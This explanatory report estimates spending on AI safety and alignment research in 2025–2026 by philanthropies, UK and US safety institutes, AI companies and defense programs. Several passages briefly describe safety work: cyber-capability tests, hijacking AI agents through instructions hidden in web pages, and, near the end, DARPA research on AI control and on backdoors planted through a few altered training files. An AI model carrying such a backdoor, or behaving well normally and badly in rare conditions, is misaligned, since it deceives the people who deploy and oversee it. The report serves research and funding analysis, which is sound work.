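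The upper figure is probably too high, because Macroscopic's only named AI program is in governance and many of Jaan Tallinn's priorities at SFF concern laws and restrictions on AI. But Longview doesn't publish enough about its grants to rule out a research share well above 45%.

Sorting individual grants by subject would be more direct, and Manifund's Trace database is the obvious source. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reported that the database covered $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants in August, and by November it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900. But AI software assigns most of the subject labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Some of the totals are also rough guesses for funders that don't report their giving. Unless a person checked a sample, a split based on Trace would look more precise than the one above but wouldn't be more reliable.

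### Plans and commitments for 2026

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure has referred to different things during the year. In a hiring notice that closed in May, Coefficient planned to allocate around $1 billion "across AI safety and catastrophic biorisk". Its careers material used the same total for its AI and biosecurity funds together. Around the same time, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient advises.

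By September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and had separately committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. If that were right and $150 million of it went to biosecurity, at most $850 million would be left for AI. But $1 billion for AI is the better figure, because the September statement is newer and more specific.

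Coefficient did not foresee this growth. Berger warned in a March 12 letter that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organizations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Its public lists are far behind these statements. They show $240.6 million for 2026 in the AI fund and $46.3 million in the GCR Opportunities Fund. They omit $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving; at least $70 million for Redwood; and $10 million for an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety. These three grants bring the identifiable total to about $527 million. Together they come to at least $240 million, more than the high estimate for all philanthropic alignment research in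 2025.

Large multi-year grants also inflate the 2026 figures. Redwood's money covers two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has $68 million for three years, and Kairos, a fieldbuilding group, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two. Together these grants total $188 million, but only about $83 million would fall in the first year if each were split evenly. It is also unclear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes its investments in for-profit AI companies. Coefficient donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which says Coefficient expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

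The OpenAI Foundation is the largest uncertainty after Coefficient. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that it awarded $40.5 million to community groups that December, and repeats a commitment to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all programs, including medical research and jobs.

Only part of that money is for AI safety. In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Manifund reached its figure of $250 million by assuming that much more will follow. The foundation describes model safety, which includes independent testing and basic safety research, as one strand of its work alongside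 biosecurity. It also supports cybersecurity and work on AI's effects on young people, so the share for alignment research could be modest.

Other rows are also uncertain. Manifund's bulletin lists AISTOF at $40 million for 2026, while its Trace database estimates $25 million. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals during the year but had announced no winners by November. SFF's published figures are recommendations, not payments. The total for its main round fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the first announcement, and SFF publicly withdrew one grant.

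For 2026, Coefficient's identifiable grants, SFF's recommendations, and the grants that BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund had made by November come to about $608 million. Replacing Coefficient's identifiable grants with its full $1 billion raises the total to $1.08 billion. Including all the funders' plans and subtracting overlaps gives $1.80 billion. The $1.08 billion total is a reasonable minimum for the year if Coefficient does what it expects, since it includes no money from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic or Astralis.

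### Growth so far and forecasts of new money

Spending on AI safety has grown substantially from a small base. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the total was about $9 million in 2017. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on reducing risk from AI in 2020. Coefficient alone gave about $73 million in 2022 and about $46 million in 2023. Such swings are partly due to multi-year grants, which are counted in full in a single year.

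These older figures mostly cover work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, a narrower category than the one in Manifund's table. Coefficient's own series shows the growth since then more clearly, with technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

Forecasts for later years depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the two offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to around $40 billion across all causes. He added that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of it to expect.

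PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth could go to AI safety. The model estimates how much the foundation and founders could sell, how much they would give away each year and what share of that would go to AI safety. In its base case, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, mostly because the model assumes that both fortunes become easy to sell in 2028. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. If the founders owned one percentage point more or less of Anthropic, the yearly total would change by about $326 million.

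The same model assumes that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, because it would lack enough people and organizations. That leaves a backlog of about $20 billion by 2032. Muehlhauser instead places the bottleneck among grantmakers, who have to find and vet projects. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient alone is on track to commit more in 2026 than the model assumes the whole field could use in 2028. The two figures don't directly conflict, because the model defines AI safety more strictly, with a 2025 baseline of only $0.22 billion, and commitments can take years to spend. But they suggest that funders can hand out money faster than the model assumes, whether or not researchers can use it well.

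## How much do government safety institutes and civilian science agencies spend?

The British and American governments budgeted roughly $94 million to $164 million for civilian AI safety in 2025. Between $10 million and $76 million of that was for alignment research. Most of the money is for the UK's AI Security Institute. The safety institutes' budgets are easier to find than the costs of DARPA's programs, but they rarely separate research from testing. Some of the money the institutes hand out also comes from companies and philanthropies.

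### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. That is $88.4 million at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026), which converts £120 million to $161 million. Applying a single rate from October 2026 to the whole period is crude, but a five-cent difference would change the institute's budget by only $3.3 million.

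The same plan gives the institute £60 million ($80.4 million) a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. This is 9% less than in 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation, though DSIT describes it as funding to "maintain current operations". The department warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what organizations actually spend.

These plans are already out of date, because the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24. This would triple the budget to £180 million if it all arrived in one year, or raise it to £100 million a year if it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28.

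The October Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The wide civilian count would include this unit but not the £60 million National Cyber Shield, because the Shield uses AI to defend networks and does nothing to make the AI itself safer. A £165 million biosecurity initiative is borderline, since some funders list biological threat detection under AI safety. None of this money affects the 2025 figures.

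Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its funding may therefore move to another set of accounts, which could make later budgets harder to trace.

DSIT does not divide the institute's budget between alignment research and other work, but the institute's priorities suggest that much of it goes to security. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that he had dropped "Safety" from the institute's name because the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects that include preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure (Government Technology, *New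 Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The institute's clearest spending on alignment is through a different fund, and it provides only part of that fund's money.

### Counting the Alignment Project once

The Alignment Project gives researchers grants of up to £1 million each. It started with a little over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 30, 2025). In February 2026 the institute added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million ($36.2 million), and announced the first 60 grants, which average about £450,000.

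The public backers are the institute itself, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, ARIA (a British agency for ambitious research) and UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder. The corporate backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Two philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, also contributed, and both have rows in the philanthropic total. Manifund writes that nobody has published the amount each backer gave, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million.

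This makes the fund easy to count twice. A total that adds the £27 million fund to the institute's budget, the philanthropies' giving and the companies' safety spending would double-count the contributions from the institute, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI. Those contributions could make up nearly all of the fund, so the error could be up to $36.2 million.

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each pound under its original funder. Public contributions stay in public budgets, philanthropic ones in the philanthropic total and corporate ones in the companies' spending. The wide count then doesn't need a separate row for the fund.

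The narrow count is harder, because the institute's budget covers much more than alignment research. It needs an estimate of the fund's public share:

| Step | £ million | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced by February 2026 | 27.0 | 36.2 |
| Less OpenAI's contribution | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Most that public bodies can have given | 21.4 | 28.7 |
| Public share if they gave half of the first £15 million and nothing later | 7.5 | 10.1 |

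The last row is an assumption, and the row above it is certainly too high because it assigns no share to the other companies and the philanthropies. Some corporate support may also come as free computing or access to models instead of cash. HM Treasury, for example, expects up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, and these credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

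The amount counted for 2025 also depends on how years are defined. In February 2026 the UK government described the £27 million as "now available", while The Alignment Project says on its page that the fund awarded it in the first round. Both descriptions fit the British financial year 2025/26. Counting by calendar year and date of award would put the whole round in 2026 and leave nothing for 2025.

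### CAISI and the rest of NIST's AI work

The American institute is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The budget documents use CAISI, which is also the acronym of Canada's safety institute, so a careless search could confuse the two governments' spending.

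NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million and requests another $16 million.

| NIST, $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI work, appropriated | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| All AI work, obligated or planned | 38.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| CAISI | Not shown separately | 11.0 | 27.0 |

The first two rows show that the amount an agency commits in a year can differ substantially from its appropriation. NIST committed three-quarters of its fiscal 2025 AI appropriation that year. In fiscal 2026, it planned to commit $14 million more than its appropriation, mostly from unused 2025 funds.

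CAISI's fiscal 2025 budget was probably between $6 million and $11 million, depending on how much of the following year's $5 million increase in NIST's AI appropriation went to CAISI. The lower figure applies if CAISI received the whole increase, and the higher figure applies if it received none.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides, gives a different figure for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 request, $28 million. The gap seems to come from inflation. The budget book adds $0.9 million to the whole AI line for rising costs and $16.1 million for CAISI, whereas the slides assign the full $17 million to CAISI. Both methods end at $73 million for NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure for CAISI.

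The request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, and CAISI is the only program that would get an increase. Congress may not follow the request. The House's draft gave NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than requested, but the slides show no separate amount for CAISI. A stopgap funding law signed on September 2 removed the immediate risk of a shutdown, according to Bradley's *Federal Funding Intelligence Brief (September 10, 2026)* (2026). Such laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level, so CAISI probably began fiscal 2027 funded at about $11 million a year.

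In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that an AI bill Obernolte co-wrote would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is nine times CAISI's present budget, but the bill was still a proposal in late November, and Congress would have to appropriate any money it authorized.

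The rest of NIST's AI money, at least $40 million in fiscal 2025, pays for guidelines, benchmarks and standards for measuring how well AI systems perform and how reliable and secure they are. This work is close to the military's AI assurance, but it serves a different customer. NIST presents it as support for American industry, not as AI safety, so it is included only in the high estimate of the wide count.

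### Tests of cyber and weapons abilities

Much of the work at both institutes is testing whether a commercial model could help someone cause serious harm. To test a model's hacking ability, for example, an evaluator can build a copy of a company network on isolated computers and leave known weaknesses in it. The evaluator gives the model an intruder's usual tools and records how many steps of a break-in it completes, then repeats the trial because a model can fail one time and succeed the next. Weapons are harder to test because evaluators can't let a model help build one, so they rely on indirect tests, such as harmless laboratory tasks that use similar skills or questions that specialists find difficult.

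Like defense testers, safety institutes need realistic conditions and tasks that were not in the model's training data, and they need to test again when the model changes. But a high score on a hacking test is a cause for concern, and a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools. Pentagon testers can interpret a poor result more easily, because a drone classifier that misses half the trucks isn't ready for use, whatever the reason.

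The Pentagon can also set requirements for the systems it buys and reject any that fail to meet them. CAISI evaluates products that companies built for the public, including Chinese products, and its results alone do not keep a product off the market.

Some of CAISI's work is closer to defense assurance. The proposed money would pay for finding vulnerabilities as well as dangerous abilities. Checking whether an outsider can take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page tests the agent's resistance to attack, much like TrojAI's work on hidden triggers. This work still counts as civilian spending because the Commerce Department pays for it.

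The wide civilian count therefore includes tests of cyber and weapons abilities, while the narrow count includes them only when they improve the science of evaluation. Routine testing is difficult to separate from research on tests, because the same employees may run a test one month and improve its design the next.

Of the $16 million increase requested for CAISI, NIST assigns $11 million to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. Research therefore makes up at most 31% of the increase, which is a generous estimate because the $5 million is also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The 34 new posts include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. CAISI expects to publish eight test reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

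A NIST presentation (2026) lists CAISI's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, its adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. None of these is alignment, so CAISI's spending may add nothing to the narrow count.

### ARIA, the National Science Foundation and other countries

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, pays for research on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. The idea is to combine an AI system with a formal model of its surroundings and a precise rule. For a power grid, the rule might be that no line carries more than its rated load. A separate program accepts the AI's plan only if there is a proof that the plan obeys the rule in the model. The proof gives little assurance if the model leaves out something important about the real grid, such as a line weakened by ice.

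ARIA's work on guaranteed-safe AI belongs in the narrow count because its purpose is to keep AI systems within limits that people set. It is also among the civilian work most similar to DARPA's AI Quantified. DSIT gives only ARIA's total budget, £184 million in 2025/26 and £220 million in 2026/27, which includes subjects unrelated to AI. The high estimate assumes that 10% of the 2025/26 budget, or $24.7 million, went to guaranteed-safe AI. Each percentage point would change this estimate by $2.5 million.

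The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made grants for research on safe learning-enabled systems, partly with philanthropic money. Only the federal share counts as public spending. The estimates below exclude NSF, so they are too low by whatever federal money it committed to such grants in 2025.

The counts also omit the safety institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the European Union's AI Office. If each of these five bodies had CAISI's budget, they would add $55 million to the wide count. The AI Office would add much less to the narrow count, because enforcing a law is governance, not alignment research.

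### The public part of the two civilian counts

The table uses the British financial year 2025/26 and the American fiscal year 2025, which overlap by six months. It assumes that the UK institute paid the whole public share of the Alignment Project from its £66 million budget. The high narrow estimate adds $18.7 million, calculated by applying CAISI's 31% research share to what remains of the UK institute's budget after its largest possible contribution to the Alignment Project.

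| 2025, $ million | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Wide, low | Wide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, with the public share of the Alignment Project | 10.1 | 47.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| ARIA's guaranteed-safe AI | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| CAISI | 0.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| NIST's other AI work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Total | 10.1 | 75.5 | 94.4 | 164.1 |

The low end of the wide range is fairly reliable because nearly all of it comes from a published British budget. The narrow range is much less reliable. Its low end excludes all the alignment research by the UK institute's own staff, and its high end applies an American ratio to a British organization with different priorities. The high end may also include ARIA's gift to the Alignment Project twice, once in its own row and once in the institute's. An official breakdown of the institute's £66 million would improve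 the estimate more than any other document.

CAISI's budget is close in size to the Pentagon's $8.9 million Responsible AI line. Both support adversarial testing of the most advanced models, but the Pentagon line also pays for tools for the department's own users, while CAISI mostly evaluates models that anyone can buy or download. The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget. The Pentagon's line has had no money since fiscal 2025, though its work may continue elsewhere.

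## How much do AI companies spend on alignment?

No leading AI company is known to publish an audited budget for alignment research, and no filing, system card or safety roadmap found from 2026 contains one. An indirect estimate based on staff numbers and computing costs puts total spending for 2025 between $229 million and $2.5 billion. The range is wide because the companies keep most of the inputs private.

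Anthropic came closest to disclosing its spending in 2026, when it had to file a prospectus to sell shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft that Reuters reviewed in September. It told investors that the returns on that spending were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. The company filed a public version of nearly 440 pages on October 26. Any figure for safety spending in that filing should replace the estimate below.

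### Staff, computing and a promise from 2023

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

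Glass.ai counted broadly, including security staff, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. But a search of public profiles also misses people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low, though none offered better ones.

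Computing is the other large cost. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes the share of its own computing that goes to safety. In a sample week, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development (R&D) and 12% of its computing for research by AI agents, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week ran from July 13 to 20, and safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic produced these figures itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such measurements in future.

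In 2023 OpenAI pledged a much larger share, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to the work of a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year it dissolved the team, and both leaders left. It is unclear how much of the computing power the team received, so the pledge can't be used to estimate spending in 2025.

### Grants and computing for outside researchers

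The companies also fund some outside research, but the known cash amounts are small. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund raised over $10 million, partly from philanthropists, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the UK's Alignment Project. Even if the companies had provided both sums in full in 2025, the total would add about 8% to the low estimate.

Anthropic has committed a larger sum, $200 million, for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is economic and social research, so it doesn't belong in the alignment total.

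In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* gives the schedule as $50 million a year for five years. Researchers will get access to computers run by Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain rather than cash, and this access may cost Nvidia less than its stated value. Most of it is for the wider safety and security research community, and some will go to Imperial College London and to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. Their plans include robotics and new open-source AI designs, so only part of the pledge is likely to support alignment research, and none of it counts toward spending in 2025.

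### What counts as safety work?

A company can make a model safer and easier to sell with the same work. In one common training method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the company then trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If the raters mark down dangerous advice and confusing answers, the model gives less of both, which makes it safer and a better product. The company pays for one group of raters and one training run, and the bill doesn't separate safety spending from product spending.

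When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so its 6% figure is deliberately low. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing for safety alone, 20% for both purposes, and 74% for capability alone (invented numbers). Safety's share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 16% if half of the dual-purpose work counts, and 26% if all of it does. The ambiguous share could be large in practice. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of R&D computing spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, so most of the money went to experiments and other work whose purpose is harder to tell from outside.

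*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for a different reason, which is to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather classify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety. This makes sense for a limit, because companies would have a motive to relabel their work, but an estimate of safety spending that used the same rule would be too low.

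Staff are also hard to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic reported moving staff to security or reliability work. An engineer who makes a model harder to steal belongs in the wide civilian count, which includes security, but not in the narrow one. An engineer who makes agents fail less often on long tasks could belong in both counts if the agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal, or in neither if they failed because they lost their network connection.

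These differences make the published shares hard to compare. The last row below is an invented example of a company's disclosure from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), useful only for showing how the denominator can change.

| Basis | Safety share | Share of what | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's count | 3.4% | Employees of four companies | Alignment, security and protection of users |
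| Anthropic, all R&D | 6% | R&D computing in one week | Alignment, interpretability, evaluation and similar work |
| Anthropic, R&D by AI agents | 12% | Computing for that research in the same week | The same |
| Larsen and Dean | 4% | All computing, including service to customers | R&D that does not improve capabilities |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of all their computing to safety, for example 25%. That is more than four times the share Anthropic reported, and Anthropic's share would be lower if its total included customer computing.

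Publications are a weaker guide to spending. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had an AI model judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But commenters pointed out that Anthropic puts many alignment posts on a separate site that Finke did not search. They added that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so a company could triple its spending on capability without changing the share of its publications that are about safety.

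### A low and a high estimate for 2025

The estimate multiplies the number of alignment researchers by the yearly cost of each, then adds the cost of computing. It covers only the four companies in Glass.ai's count. In the low case, half of the 373 people counted do alignment research. The high case includes all 373, which would be right if Glass.ai missed as many alignment researchers as it included people doing other work. The count dates from March 2026, so it may be somewhat high for 2025.

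The low case assumes that each researcher costs $350,000 a year. According to Manifund, the nonprofit behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised a pay range for engineers that topped out at that amount. Leading AI companies probably pay more, and employing someone costs more than their salary.

The high case uses $3.0 million, Anthropic's average annual cost per employee, excluding computing and infrastructure. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, so costs were about $17.0 billion. Excluding the $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure leaves about $8.0 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about $1.5 million per employee for six months, or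 $3.0 million a year.

The 2025 accounts give a similar result. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts revenue per employee a year earlier at $1.4 million, which implies roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025. Costs other than computing were $5.3 billion that year, or about $2.7 million per employee. Both averages include company-wide expenses such as lawyers and advertising, so a researcher may well cost much less.

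Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025 and had about $4.6 billion in revenue. The high case treats all the computing as R&D, and 6% of it is $440 million. The low case assumes that the computing used to serve customers cost no more than they paid. That leaves $2.73 billion for R&D, and 6% of it is $164 million. Both cases apply the 6% share, which comes from one week of 2026, to all of 2025. If the true share was one percentage point lower, the low figure would fall by $27 million.

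The other three companies have published no comparable share. The low case therefore counts no safety computing for them, while the high case assumes they used as much per safety employee as Anthropic. This brings the four companies' total to $1,379 million.

The next table starts from the low total of $229 million and raises one input at a time.

| Input | Low | High | Added to the low total, $ million |
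|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 187 | 373 | 65 |
| Yearly cost of each, without computing | $0.35 million | $3.0 million | 496 |
| Anthropic's R&D computing | $2.73 billion | $7.33 billion | 276 |
| Safety computing at the other three companies | None | Anthropic's rate per safety employee | 350 |

The cost of a researcher changes the result more than any other single input. Raising both computing inputs at once adds more, $1,215 million, because they are multiplied together. The number of researchers, which the companies disputed with Olson, affects the result least in the low case.

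For the wide civilian count, the low case uses all 373 people. The high case uses twice that number, a guess meant to allow for the companies' objections.

| 2025, $ million | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Wide, low | Wide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and overhead | 65 | 1,119 | 131 | 2,238 |
| Computing | 164 | 1,379 | 164 | 1,379 |
| Total | 229 | 2,498 | 295 | 3,617 |

Actual spending probably falls between the low and high totals. The low totals include no safety computing for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which must have used some. The high totals include a full share of company overhead for each researcher and count the computing that served Anthropic's customers as research.

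### Research by AI agents

Headcount is becoming a worse measure of research effort. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, almost six for every employee. In September, its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code. If an alignment researcher who used to run one experiment at a time now has ten agents running ten, the company spends more on computing but the same amount on salaries.

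Safety research may be especially affected, because its share of agent-driven computing at Anthropic was twice its share of all R&D computing. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. For example, a researcher who spends a month working out what a model's hidden goals would look like may use almost no computing.

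This is a smaller problem for the 2025 estimate, because Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D as late as February 2026. "Led" here means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. By August it led 26%. Computing costs were rising too, and 6% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would be $537 million, more than the high figure for all of 2025.

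Estimates of the other companies' computing based on staff numbers will also become less reliable if some companies give each researcher many more agents than others do. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. For 2026 and later, these disclosures would help more than a better staff count.

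## Does defense assurance money pay for the same research as alignment money?

Some defense assurance money pays for the same research as alignment money, but probably less than half. Between 11% and 78% of the money in the narrow defense count pays for research comparable to alignment work. The range is wide mainly because several programs fit both descriptions.

The most detailed evidence comes from AI Forge, a program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026 with CAISI. It offers universities money for research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack). AI Forge began too late to affect the fiscal 2025 count, but DARPA has published a full description of the research it wants.

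### How AI Forge works

The program began with a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's research agenda, quotes the sentence as calling for a DARPA-led program with CAISI and NSF "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies at a workshop, where they agreed on the problems that became the agenda's 15 research challenges.

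The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the program, but a Governing Council chooses the projects. GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, describes the process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. The council invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners, who sign 12-month subcontracts with Riverside Research. New cycles should open about every six months.

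GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of the program. NSF and CAISI are civilian, and the other 11 are military or intelligence bodies, including IARPA, CDAO and Special Operations Command. The list doesn't show how much each sponsor pays, or whether all of them pay. Those amounts will matter for totals from 2026 onward, because NSF's contribution is civilian money and DARPA's is defense money, so including the whole program in both totals would count it twice.

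In a request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to make "several" awards a year, for projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead. DARPA's page for the program gives no total budget. If "several" means four to ten, the awards would total $6 million to $15 million a year at the first-cycle cap, or $3 million to $30 million at project costs of $750,000 to $3 million. Even $30 million would be less than the $36 million Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research in a single grant.

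These amounts exclude the cost of computing. Teams estimate their computing needs separately, and DARPA promises them access to large-scale computing and advanced models without specifying who will pay. If AI companies donate the access, it should be counted as company spending.

GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Its *AI Forge* reports that the first application round has closed. The program is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants from researchers, but not yet of how they use the money.

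### Sorting the 15 challenges

An alignment funder would probably recognize eight of the challenges as alignment research, because they concern a model's own behavior and would matter just as much without a military customer. Five fall in between, because the trouble could come from an attacker, a supplier or the surroundings as easily as from the model. The other two are specific to military use, because they depend on conditions such as combat or the certification of defense systems.

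| Group | Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alignment funder would recognize it | Causes of a model's behavior; automated explanations; understanding AI agents; judging AI-generated science | Four challenges on keeping AI systems within their operators' intentions | None | 8 |
| In between | Tracing failures that follow many steps | One challenge on recording where a system's parts came from | Corrupted training data; attackers that adapt; groups of agents with compromised members | 5 |
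| Specific to military use | None | None | Learning during a mission; benchmarks for certifying national security systems | 2 |

DARPA uses "control" more broadly than Redwood, which plans for models that work against their users. DARPA means any technique for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the definition of alignment.

Judging AI-generated science belongs in the first group. Suppose an AI system proposes a new battery material and explains why it should work. A laboratory might need months to test the material, and the specialists deciding whether to test it may not understand the explanation. DARPA wants methods that combine expert opinion with automated judges, and ways to test whether those judges are reliable. Both DARPA and alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of systems whose work people cannot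 fully check. The problem is the same in military and civilian laboratories.

Defense research on corrupted training data partly overlaps with alignment research. According to DARPA, a small, fixed number of altered files can plant a backdoor in a model, and nobody can guarantee the integrity of data collected from across the internet. DARPA therefore wants to limit how much any suspect portion of the data can influence a model. It also wants behavioral tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the altered files. An alignment funder could clearly use the tests, because even without an attacker, a model might learn to behave well in ordinary conditions and badly in rare ones. Limiting the influence of suspect data would help less with a flaw that no particular file caused.

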